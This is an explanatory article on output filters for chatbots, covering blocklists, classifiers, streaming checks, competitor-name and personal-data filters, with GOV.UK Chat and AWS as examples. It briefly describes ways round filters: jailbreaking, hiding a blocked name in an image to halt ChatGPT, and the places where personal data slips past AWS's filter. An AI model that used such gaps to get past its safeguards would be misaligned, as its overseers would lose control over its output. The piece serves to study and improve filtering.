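# Filtering language-model responses after generation: blocklists, rewriting and harmful answers that look reasonable

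## What an output filter is and what its rules can refer to

An output filter is a program that checks a language model's response after the model generates it, then passes it to the user, changes it or replaces it. Companies and public bodies use these filters on chatbots and writing assistants, mainly to keep users from seeing abuse, personal data and costly statements. Cloud providers sell them ready-made, usually as "guardrails", a loose term that also covers checks on what users type. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that most closed models that developers rent over the internet have some built-in filtering of input and output. Developers who run open models often have to build their own.

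### From question to screen

A customer of an online kitchen equipment shop writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's software adds instructions that the customer never sees ("answer politely, and only from our returns policy") and relevant text, in this case the returns page. The message, instructions and added text together form the prompt. The model generates a response to it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

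The response then goes to the filter. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical arrangement, sold by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The service first checks the customer's question, running all the checks in parallel to save time. If the question fails any of them, the customer gets a message that the shop wrote beforehand. Otherwise, the model answers and the service checks the answer. If the answer passes, the customer sees it unchanged. If it fails, the service replaces it with the prepared message or masks its sensitive parts. The shop pays only for the check when a question is blocked, but it pays for two checks and the model's generation when an answer is blocked.

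The shop has earlier chances to prevent a bad answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make bad answers less likely, but the model's developer usually does this, long before the shop uses the model. Instructions in the prompt are easy to change, but the model may not follow them. Screening the prompt works against improper requests, but it doesn't help with the kettle question, which is innocent and can only go wrong in the answer. An output filter checks the actual words, whatever led the model to produce them, but it doesn't improve the model and can act only once there is text to inspect.

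GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from the British government's website, combines all of these. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes the system in *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record issued in October 2025. Anthropic trained the model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the government did no further training. The model has instructions to use only GOV.UK content. Regular expressions, which are text patterns such as "text, an @ sign, more text", search each question for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and the system rejects any question with a match. Finally, a language model checks the answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user sees it. The department says this last check is "very likely" to catch personal data that the patterns miss, but it gives no measured rate.

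### Errors, and how common they are

A policy is the rule that separates forbidden responses from permitted ones. The simplest way to enforce one is a blocklist, a list of words, phrases or names that trigger the filter. A classifier is a trained model that scores a text for some category, such as abuse, and the filter compares that score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a response that scores 0.85 fails and one that scores 0.75 passes. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden responses but also stops more permitted ones. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes the same choice using named levels. A filter set to HIGH strength blocks a text even when the classifier has only LOW confidence that it is violent.

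A false positive is a permitted response that the filter stops or alters. A false negative is a forbidden response that it lets through.

When a response fails, the filter can block it. It can also mask part of the response, replacing a detected name with a label such as {NAME}, or rewrite the response so that it passes, by deleting or substituting words or by asking the model again. Finally, it can log the failure and let the text through unchanged. AWS recommends only logging failures before a filter goes live, so that the operator can see what the filter would have stopped and adjust it.

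That trial period matters because a filter that makes few errors can still stop more acceptable answers than harmful ones. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 1,000 break the policy. If the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest, it would stop 950 answers that break the policy and 9,990 acceptable ones.

| | Answers that break the policy | Permitted answers | Total |
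|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Filter lets through | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are right. The filter is still useful, since customers now see 50 forbidden answers instead of 1,000. But it also blocks more than ten good answers for each forbidden one it stops.

This happens because violations are rare, meaning that their base rate is low. If 100,000 of the million answers broke the policy, the same filter would raise 95,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, and 91% of its alarms would be right. With only 1,000 violations, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1% before even half the alarms were right. Accuracy on a test set in which half the examples are bad is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will behave in a shop where almost all of the answers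 are fine. How much the false alarms hurt depends on what the filter does with the answers it flags. Logging nearly ten thousand acceptable answers wastes somebody's time, while blocking them leaves customers who ask about problems such as cracked kettles without a reply.

### A design choice at GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds GOV.UK Chat, had to weigh these errors against cost and speed. Its engineers recorded their decision in a note, *Output guardrails*, on 9 July 2024. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, had drawn out problematic answers that the team did not believe better instructions could prevent. So the team wanted a check on the finished answer, and considered three ways to build one.

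The team could call a language model once for each rule. That would be flexible and would show which rule an answer had broken, but it would be slow and expensive. A single call with all the rules in one prompt would be faster and cheaper, but a long, complicated prompt might fail. The team could also fine-tune a model, which means training an existing one further on examples of the task. It expected this option to be accurate but to require a large training set and later retraining.

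The team chose the single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o, made after the model had generated the answer. In tests, this had been accurate enough and had taken less time and money than several calls. The approaching live pilot also influenced the choice. The team had a weaker case against fine-tuning. It had done some preliminary work with GPT-3.5 but conceded that it would have no evidence-based comparison. It singled out the false-positive rate for attention because wrongly stopped answers would restrict what the service could do. It called missed violations "acceptable in a closed pilot".

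That ranking suits a trial with a limited set of users, but the service has since grown beyond that stage. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that the team strengthened the output checks before a larger pilot in November 2024, but that jailbreaking, or tricking a model into producing forbidden output, remained possible. GDS's *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) shows that Claude models were writing the answers by summer 2025. The filter kept its basic design after the change of supplier. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, documentation that the team last updated in April 2026, it is still a separate model call on the finished answer. It returns "False" for an acceptable answer, or "True" with the numbers of the rules that the answer broke. The rules cover topics that include personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, but GDS keeps the exact list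 in a private repository. Another check looks for jailbreak attempts in the user's question. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the launch in the government's mobile app on 14 May 2026.

How well the filter works is harder to say. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a report on two pilots with some 26,000 questions, GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts and wrote that its guardrails had stopped them all. That count can only include attempts that somebody noticed. GDS gave no false-positive rate, the number its engineers had worried about in 2024. It reported that the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. The other 12% may include both wrongly stopped answers and questions that the system could not answer with confidence, and the figure does not separate the two.

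### Streamed text

Users in the pilots also complained about speed. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when GDS simulated a faster service. One remedy is streaming, which shows the first words while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked it in tests, but GDS found it would have to redesign some of its guardrails first. The app described in GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) shows a loading indicator while the system prepares its answer.

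A filter built for complete answers can't judge a response until the model stops. The operator can either hold the text back until the filter has checked it or show it and risk having to cut it off. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) call both options undesirable in *Predict, Don't React*. AWS offers customers both, as described in *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. By default, the service collects a stretch of text, checks it and then releases it, which adds a delay. In the other mode, it sends the text immediately and checks it in the background, so the user may read something forbidden before the filter stops the rest. AWS does not support masking in this second mode, presumably because it can't hide a phone number that is already on the screen.

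Holding text back in small pieces shortens the delay, but the pieces are hard to judge. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. Suppose the shop's model writes "We will refund you in full if the kettle was faulty when it arrived." The text up to "in full" is an unconditional promise, even though the whole sentence describes the returns policy accurately.

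Filters that do well on complete responses can do badly when they check a response sentence by sentence. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several filters on StreamSafe, a test set of their own. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, scored 95.3 out of 100 on complete responses using F1, a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When it was run after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe responses at least once. Part of the reason is that more checks create more chances for error. A filter that erred on 1% of its checks, independently each time, would wrongly stop almost 10% of ten-sentence answers. Training also contributes. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue that filters trained on full texts are less accurate on partial ones because they were never trained on them. In *ADTGuard*,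 Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a label on a whole response does not show a filter where the harm begins.

Newer filters are trained on partial text. Yu and colleagues built one that checks each sentence while the model writes the next, so the user sees each sentence slightly after the model writes it. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. Kavumba and colleagues trained their filter to predict how harmful a partial response would be once finished. For each partial response, they sampled sixteen continuations from other models, scored the finished texts for harm and trained the filter to predict the average score. Of 813 unsafe responses, it flagged 92.6% by the end of the sentence where the harm began and 2.5% later, and it missed 4.9%.

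These are good results for a hard task, but violations are so rare that most alarms would still be false. At a false-positive rate of 7.41%, the shop's million answers would produce about 74,000 false alarms, compared with some 900 violations caught within two sentences. Ordinary talk of kettles is probably easier to judge than benchmark text, some of which researchers choose because it is safe but resembles something unsafe, so the shop's real rate should be lower. The shop would have to log its own traffic to find out how much lower.

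### What a rule can refer to

All these figures concern rules against abuse, violence and the like, which a careful reader could apply from the conversation alone. Other rules need more information. A policy may refer to any of four things, and the shop could have a rule about each.

1. The characters in a response. "No answer may contain the name of our competitor." A program can check this by comparing strings of letters, as the word filters in AWS's *Create your guardrail* do with profanity and competitors' names.
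2. Its meaning. "No answer may insult the customer." The sentence "Some people should not be trusted with a kettle" contains no word that belongs on a blocklist. Catching it takes a classifier or a second language model.
3. Facts outside it. "Every refund period we state must be the real one." If the shop allows 30 days, "You have 60 days to return it" is false, though it is as polite and clear as the true version. The filter needs the returns policy itself. AWS sells checks of this sort too, and gives the example of a chatbot that may recommend only products in stock.
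4. Other responses. "We may offer the £20 goodwill voucher to no more than 200 customers." The 201st offer breaks the rule, and it may match the first word for word.

The same policy can fall under more than one of these, depending on how strictly the shop means it. "Do not give out phone numbers" concerns characters, but "Do not give out customers' phone numbers" depends on a fact, whose number it is, since the shop's own helpline is also a phone number.

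Operators often enforce a rule that is hard to check by using a simpler check. For example, the shop could try to prevent false promises about refunds by blocking every answer that contains the word "refund". This would block the correct answers to the cracked-kettle question and still allow "We'll send your money back, no questions asked."

Checking one answer at a time can't enforce the voucher rule, however good the classifier is. The interface described in AWS's *Concepts* accepts either one message or a sequence of messages from a longer conversation, so a filter can check earlier messages if the shop's software sends them. But the 200 vouchers went to customers in 200 different conversations, so the shop would have to count the vouchers itself.

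## Word lists for profanity and competitor names

A program checks an answer against a word list by comparing letters, but someone first has to decide which letters count as the same and where a word begins and ends. Many of the best-known filter mistakes come from those two decisions.

### How a program matches a list

Suppose the kitchen shop's blocklist contains the word "ass", and the model writes, "The Glass Casserole Dish is back in stock." A typical program handles the answer like this:

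1. It normalises the text, which means putting it into a standard form. It turns capitals into small letters and often replaces accented or unusual characters with plain ones. Otherwise "Idiot" at the start of a sentence would not match "idiot" on the list, and a disguised spelling could get through.
2. It splits the text into words, usually at spaces and punctuation marks.
3. It compares the text with the list. Substring matching looks for the listed letters anywhere, so "glass" and "casserole" both set it off. Whole-word matching requires a listed entry to equal a complete word, so the answer passes.
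4. If it finds a match, it blocks the answer, masks the word or logs the event.

spaCy, an open-source library for processing language, has a tool that searches for long lists of terms, either in the exact text or in a lowercased copy. Its developers recommend rules where there is a more or less finite number of things to find, such as the names of countries. That describes a shop's competitors fairly well. It doesn't describe insults, which a model can make out of perfectly ordinary words.

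The second step also assumes that words have spaces between them. Written Chinese doesn't use them, so a filter has to estimate word boundaries or match substrings. German joins words into compounds, so a filter that matches substrings would find "sex" in *Staatsexamen* (state examination).

### The Scunthorpe problem

Companies have made embarrassing mistakes with substring matching for thirty years. When the American internet provider AOL came to Britain in 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe could not open accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. AOL first responded by changing the spelling. According to the online newsletter Tedium (2016), customer support told one resident that his town was now spelled "Sconthorpe" for signing in. Programmers have called this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem ever since.

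Automatic filters still find slurs inside longer words. They had been finding a racial slur in Shub-Niggurath, the name of a god in the Cthulhu Mythos horror stories, and in October 2026 the game publisher Chaosium gave this as a main reason for renaming the god.

The usual fix for a wrongly blocked word is a list of exceptions. In 2008 the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because its filter worked partly by sound and matched the first syllable to a swear word. The town then added its name to the exceptions. This works, but operators normally add an exception only after somebody complains.

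Whole-word matching would have let Scunthorpe through, but it misses variants. A list containing "idiot" doesn't catch "idiots" or "idiotic" unless somebody adds every form or the program first reduces each word to its base form. Whole-word matching can also act on harmless uses of a listed word. In 2008, an American news site that automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual" changed the sprinter Tyson Gay's name to Tyson Homosexual. In 2011, an English council's security software flagged a councillor's email for containing "faggots", a local word for meatballs.

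The word filter in Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service described earlier, takes the strict approach. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, it looks for exact matches in the user's message, the model's response or both. An operator can switch on AWS's profanity list and add up to 10,000 entries, such as competitors' names, each no more than three words long. AWS does not explain there whether a plural or a capital letter breaks an exact match, so an operator should test both. AWS continually updates the profanity list, so an answer that passed in spring may fail in autumn even if the operator has changed nothing.

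### Scoring sentences instead of looking up words

A classifier might catch the insult about people who should not be trusted with a kettle, because it was trained on abusive text and processes the whole sentence.

IBM supplies a filter for hate, abuse and profanity with watsonx.ai, its service for building applications on language models. According to IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content*, the filter splits a text into sentences and scores each for how likely it is to contain such content. The operator can set the threshold from 0.0 to 1.0, where 1.0 turns the filter off. If the filter flags the model's output, the user sees "[Potentially harmful text removed]" instead. The filter works only in English.

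The gain over a word list may be smaller than one would hope. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five freely available systems on sentences from HateCheck, a public test suite written by experts. One group of sentences expressed hatred without slurs, swearing or open insults. The other group was harmless but looked similar: its sentences mentioned a minority, say, or quoted hateful language in order to object to it. Besides a word list and a toxicity classifier, the researchers tested three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. These are the English results:

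| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | Separation of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, large version | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

For the last four systems, the right-hand column gives the chance that the system scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The word list doesn't produce scores, so its figure is the average of its success rates on hateful and harmless sentences. Individual human annotators reached 0.99 on that average.

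The word list did worse than a coin toss. It caught much of the hate it found by matching words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms. Lengthening the list by keeping very common words didn't help, because it missed less hate (45.7%) but flagged 70.2% of the harmless sentences. The list matched nothing in Hindi typed in Latin letters because its Hindi entries were in the Hindi script.

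The ordinary classifier raised only slightly fewer false alarms than the list, while the guard models were clearly better at telling the groups apart. PolyGuard separated the groups best, so its 60.7% partly reflects the threshold of 0.5, and a higher threshold would have flagged fewer harmless sentences.

As with the earlier benchmarks, the shop's own false-alarm rate should be lower. The study also used the guard models outside their main purpose, which is judging requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds its own safety systems, though the study did not test those systems.

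Commercial services have similar weaknesses. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five of them, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and two parts of Google. All five missed implicit hate, such as a sentence that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin. They also flagged too much harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

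Filters also block some harmless text because its subject sounds violent. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) gave a small language model 250 safe questions with alarming vocabulary. The model left 3 unanswered on its own, and 27 went unanswered when a separate model, Jev, screened the questions first. The researchers identified refusals by searching for 14 typical phrases, and this method wrongly counted one of the 3, a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties.

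They also tried using Jev to score the finished answer whenever the question got a middling harm score. This allowed the answer to "What is suicide?", which scored only 0.03 for harm, although the question scored 0.59. But 6 of the 13 answers that Jev blocked were harmless, including one about choking an opponent in judo and one about staging a massacre for a TV show. Jev was given those answers without the questions, which probably contributed to the mistakes.

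### Quoting an insult

A word list can't distinguish an insult ("You idiot") from a report of one ("The customer called our driver an idiot"), because both contain the same word. Classifiers often fail at this too. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, the small version of Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of the sentences that quoted or mentioned hate in order to oppose it.

People also swear without insulting or quoting anyone. HateCheck contrasts a sentence that swears at women with "That's a great f\*\*\*ing idea." Four older systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but they mislabelled most sentences in which members of a group used a slur for themselves in a friendly way. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this to training data, which contains plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. If they are right, better training examples would improve a classifier more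 than a new threshold.

A filter that scores each sentence separately can also miss context from the surrounding sentences. Suppose the shop's model writes, "One reviewer was blunt. Only an idiot would pay £90 for this kettle." The first sentence shows that the second is the reviewer's opinion, but the filter scores the second on its own.

Whether blocking that answer is an error depends on the shop's rule. If the rule is to show no rude words on its screens at all, the block is correct, and a word list would have done the same with less computation. If the rule is "do not insult the customer", the block is a false positive. Staff who use the chatbot to summarise angry complaints would get false positives like this all day.

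### Higher scores for some dialects

"She at the library studying" is a normal, harmless sentence in African American English. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, gives it as an example of text that classifiers may treat unfairly. Ghimire ran a widely used toxicity classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in African American English, which had an average score of 0.28, and 10,000 in standard American English, which averaged 0.15. The classifier also flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold between the extremes, so moving the threshold wouldn't have removed the difference.

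Ghimire acknowledges that the comparison has weaknesses. He assumed that all the tweets were harmless, and a statistical model, not a person, had sorted them by dialect. The classifier is also old, and differences in the tweets' topics may explain some of the gap.

Newer models still show the pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 language models rated texts in the dialect as more toxic than texts in standard English, and all 19 rated them as less professional in tone. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that one safety filter for image generators gave harmless requests in the dialect much higher toxicity scores, while another missed harmful requests phrased in it.

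The people who label training data are part of the cause. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Sap and others in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect. A classifier trained on the original labels would have learned the annotators' mistake.

How much this matters for an output filter depends on the product. The kitchen shop's chatbot will usually answer in standard English whatever the customer writes. A writing assistant that edits or continues the user's own words will often produce dialect, so the filter could repeatedly block the same people's work.

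### Finding a competitor's name

Competitors' names cause different problems for a word list. One company can have several names, such as "JPMorgan", "JP Morgan" and "JPMC", and a name such as "Apple" can also refer to a fruit. A common design therefore adds further stages after the list.

The program first looks for an exact match. If it finds none, it runs named entity recognition, in which a trained model labels the people, organisations and places in the text. It then uses embeddings to compare each name it found with the listed competitors. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which treats the lists as vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. A score of 1 means exactly the same direction, and 0 means no relation. If "JPMC" and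 "JPMorgan" score high enough, the filter counts "JPMC" as a mention of the bank.

But similar names can belong to different companies. If the kitchen shop were called Corner Kitchen and its rival Kitchen Corner, the filter might block the shop's own name.

Protect AI, a security company, offers a *Ban Competitors Scanner* that uses named entity recognition to find organisations in a response, then checks them against the operator's list of competitors. The company tells operators to include abbreviations, subsidiaries and associated brands in the list, and warns that the scanner may remove too much because it may not fully account for context. In Protect AI's own speed test, the scan took an average of 0.12 seconds on a machine with a graphics processor and 0.7 seconds on one without, a delay that chatbot customers would notice.

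Guardrails AI, a company that publishes ready-made checks for model output, documents a filter for competitor names in *Competitor Check*. With Apple and Samsung on the list, "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" passes and "Apple just released a new iPhone" fails. Both results are correct, but the proverb is an easy test. Its "apple" has a small *a*, so even a plain comparison would let it through unless the program had lowercased the text first. Lowercasing helps to catch swear words, but it removes the best clue that a word is a name. "Apple crumble needs a deep dish" would be a harder test, and a more likely sentence in a kitchen shop. Its "Apple" has a capital letter because it starts the sentence, so the program has to use the other words to tell that it means food.

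Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* also compares the company's tool with Google's and Microsoft's, using the company's own benchmark. It reports that the Guardrails AI tool caught 82% of competitor mentions and had an F1 of 0.67, which together imply that only about 56% of its alarms were right. The other two tools wrongly flagged fewer than one in 2,000 texts without a competitor, but they missed more than half of the mentions. Guardrails AI argues that a missed mention is generally worse for a company than an extra manual review. That may be true of marketing copy, which somebody reads before it goes out. But nobody reviews a live chatbot's replies before they are sent, so false alarms affect the customer.

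### The bank example

Guardrails AI's *Check if a competitor is named* demonstrates the filter for a financial firm. The test text has seven sentences and praises five companies: Acorns, Citigroup, HSBC, JP Morgan and Santander. Each company has its own sentence, and the last sentence names all five again (with Citigroup as "Citi"), for ten mentions in total. The operator has set the filter to "fix", so the program should repair the text instead of rejecting it.

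The program replaced six mentions with the label [COMPETITOR]. The other four, two each of HSBC and Santander, stayed in the text because those banks were not on the list. The program still reported `validation_passed=True`, so any software that relied on that result would have sent the text to the customer.

Looser matching wouldn't be a good way to catch the two missing banks. A similarity threshold low enough to treat HSBC as a variant of JP Morgan would probably block bank names in general, perhaps including the operator's own.

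The list also contains a typing error. Its author wrote 17 names but left out the comma between two of them:

`"Chase" "M1 Finance",`

The example is written in Python, which joins neighbouring pieces of text that have no comma between them and gives no warning. The program therefore received 16 entries, including "ChaseM1 Finance" instead of separate entries for Chase and M1 Finance. The test could not expose the mistake because its text mentions neither company.

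The printed output also doesn't match Guardrails AI's explanation that "fix" removes every sentence that names a competitor. It keeps all seven sentences and replaces only the names. The text still advertises the competitors, describing one as a "fintech innovator" with a user-friendly app for saving and investing, and another as a "venerable institution with a rich history" that offers everything from investment banking to asset management. Someone who knows the industry could guess who they are, and anyone else could find out with a quick search.

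Removing the sentences, as described in the explanation, would have cut four of the seven and left an odder text, with an introduction about prominent companies in finance followed by praise for HSBC and Santander. Even when the matching is perfect, repairing the text afterwards is a separate problem.

The operator can restore the comma and add the two banks, but a longer list may also block harmless answers. "Chase", "Stash" and "Fidelity" are ordinary words as well as company names, and a program that matched "Citi" as a substring after lowercasing would block every answer containing "cities" or "citizens". If the operator moved the list to Amazon's filter, "JP Morgan Chase and company" would exceed the three-word limit.

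### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that whenever ChatGPT was about to write the name David Mayer, it stopped, showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names were not blocked for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, which suggests that the block was in a filter around ChatGPT and not in the models.

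An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Guardian* that one of the company's tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name. Mind Matters' *Why does OpenAI's ChatGPT crash at the name "David Mayer"?* quotes a further statement to the news site TechCrunch that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy". OpenAI gave no details of the tools. It soon unblocked Mayer's name, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that the other names still produced the error.

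The list most likely began with a legal threat. Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed corporate misconduct, but ChatGPT told users that he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. According to Ars Technica, his may have been the first name on the list. Turley (2024), a law professor in Washington, writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. He did not sue, and he writes that OpenAI never contacted him, but he later found that ChatGPT would not produce his name at all. The conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) still got no answer about him in April 2025.

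As a way to stop one false story, the block was effective, since ChatGPT can't slander a man whose name it can't write. But it also stopped every true statement about him, and everything about other people with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The real target of OpenAI's rule was a false claim, which a list of names can't recognise. (A name may also count as personal data, for which filters have separate tools.)

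The block also created a new way to attack ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the AI company Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. Ars Technica points out that website owners could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it. Users could not tell the cause from the error message, which Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who directs the university's Berkman Klein Center, called "as cryptic as Microsoft Windows' blue screen of death" (Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

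### The customer who wants a comparison

A competitor filter can do the same to a customer with a reasonable question. Suppose someone asks the kitchen shop's chatbot whether its £40 kettle is better than a rival's at £35. The model answers that both boil equally fast and the rival's has a longer guarantee. The filter then blocks the answer, or masks the name and leaves "[COMPETITOR] offers a longer guarantee". Another customer owns the rival's jug and asks whether the shop's water filters fit it. If the chatbot can't mention the jug, the shop loses a sale.

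Blocking competitor names harms honesty more than the lost answers alone would suggest. The filter allows "Ours is the best-value kettle you can buy" because it names no competitor, but blocks "[Competitor]'s kettle is £5 cheaper", which the customer could check. Over many conversations, customers see the shop's boasts without the facts that might count against those boasts.

The shop has good reasons for caution. Its model may give an outdated or invented price for the rival's kettle, and a false claim about another company can lead to a legal dispute. The shop also has no duty to advertise for other companies. But it could meet these concerns by having the chatbot reply that it can't compare products from other shops, and then give the capacity, power and guarantee of the shop's own kettle. Customers would then know to look up the rival's kettle elsewhere, whereas with a silently edited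 answer they would have no sign that anything was missing.

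## Detecting and masking personal data

The kitchen shop can list its competitors' names but not every email address or card number that its model might print, so a personal-data filter looks for types of information instead of particular words. It usually masks what it finds. Vendors call personal data PII, short for "personally identifiable information".

Presidio, Microsoft's free, open-source tool, is a common choice. Microsoft says in *Presidio* that the tool combines patterns, checksums, hand-written rules, named entity recognition and clues from nearby words, but warns that it can't guarantee the tool will find everything sensitive. PDF Tools, which sells similar software for documents, says pattern-based software typically searches for each pattern, checks the format of every match, tests the checksum if there is one, and then raises the match's score if supporting words are nearby.

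### Patterns and checksums

Email addresses are the easiest type, because almost nothing else looks like them. A simple pattern is:

`[\w.-]+@[\w-]+\.[\w.]+`

In this pattern, `\w` stands for any letter, digit or underscore. The pattern matches a run of these characters, an @ sign, another run, a dot and an ending such as "com". It finds "jo@example.com" but misses "jo at example dot com".

Identity numbers are harder to detect because other numbers and codes can have the same format. A British National Insurance number consists of two letters, six digits and a final letter, but a kettle's product code, such as KT 204815 B, could too. In its notes on Presidio, Microsoft gives the more ambiguous example of a driver's licence number that could be any nine-digit number.

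Some numbers contain a checksum, which is a digit that the issuer calculates from the others to expose typing errors. Payment cards use the Luhn algorithm:

1. Start at the right-hand end and double every second digit.
2. If doubling gives a number above 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled and undoubled. The number is valid if the sum is a multiple of 10.

Programmers often test payment software with the number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which passes the Luhn check. The check doubles the 4 and seven of the 1s, which gives 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the sum to 30, a multiple of 10, so the number is valid. If the last digit were 2, the sum would be 31 and the number would fail.

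The Luhn checksum rules out nine in ten random numbers, because whatever the first fifteen digits are, only one of the ten possible last digits makes the sum a multiple of 10. If the shop's courier used random sixteen-digit tracking numbers, about one in ten would still pass. A good card pattern also checks the opening digits, which would remove many of these false matches.

A strict checksum can also cause a false negative. If the model copies a customer's card number with one digit wrong, the number fails the checksum, and the filter may let through fifteen correct digits out of sixteen. The Cisco detector described in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) flags anything that the text presents as a card number and leaves the checksum to a later program. PDF Tools lets the operator choose whether a failed checksum rejects a match or only lowers its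 score.

Presidio's pattern-based detectors return a score of 0.85 or 1.0, depending on the checksum test, according to *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents. These scores are weights that somebody chose, not probabilities, so 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of such matches are right. The operator can set a minimum score, but Microsoft's default is 0, which sends every match to the masking step.

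### Names, addresses and nearby words

No pattern can describe people's names. "Basil Cook" is a customer's name in "Basil Cook has paid", but the same two words are an ingredient and a verb in "Basil: cook for two minutes". Presidio finds names with named entity recognition, normally using a model from spaCy, the language library described earlier. Such a model labels a word partly by the words around it, so it does worse on names, languages and kinds of text that were rare in its training data.

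Nearby words also help identify numbers. Sixteen digits are probably a card number if they follow "card number", but probably not if they follow "track your parcel". Programmers using Microsoft's Presidio can attach context words to each pattern, along with rules that confirm or reject a match. A model can learn from examples which words make a type of personal data more or less likely.

How much context a detector should require is partly a matter of definition. Hsu and Berlin quote a sentence from AI4Privacy, a public test set: "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" The number was originally labelled a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. They had a language model relabel the set under a stricter rule, which counts an ambiguous number only if the text shows what it is. For five types of number, including passports and payment cards, 59% to 86% of the positive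 examples were positive only under the old labels. Words that name the type, such as "passport", appeared in 0.24% of those examples, compared with 54.2% of the examples that were positive under both sets of labels.

The stricter rule isn't obviously right. When two other language models judged a sample of the disputed examples, their answers matched the new labels only about 70% of the time. The choice of labels still affects product comparisons, because a detector that sensibly ignores YV9022888 scores lower under the old ones.

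### Amazon's filter and what it leaves unchecked

Amazon Bedrock's filter for personal data relies mainly on a trained model. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 built-in types, from names and addresses to passwords and British tax references. The operator chooses whether to block, mask or log each type, and can add patterns for other data, such as a shop's booking numbers.

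Under the filter's definitions, a city on its own doesn't count as an address, and a name within an organisation's name doesn't count as a person's name. The filter also treats the last four digits of a card number as a card number. Shops print those digits so that customers can tell which card they used, and masking could remove them from "We refunded the card ending 1111", leaving the customer unsure which card was meant. The filter's list of data types doesn't include dates of birth, illnesses or religions.

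AWS advises operators to send the filter plenty of surrounding text rather than single words or short phrases. This advice conflicts with streaming, where small chunks work better.

AWS also documents several places where personal data gets past the filter:

- **Tool arguments.** Many models can operate other programs, or tools, by writing out an instruction for them. The filter doesn't check the contents of that instruction. AWS gives the example of a model that passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file: the address goes into the file unmasked.
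- **Tool results and descriptions.** The filter doesn't check what the shop's software returns to the model from a tool, or the text that describes each tool.
- **Logs.** If the operator has switched on logging of model calls, the log keeps the original request, whatever the filter masked. AWS sells a separate service for masking logs.
- **The filter's own record.** The technical record of a detection includes the original value, so that the shop's software can use it. A programmer who stores that record also stores the personal data.

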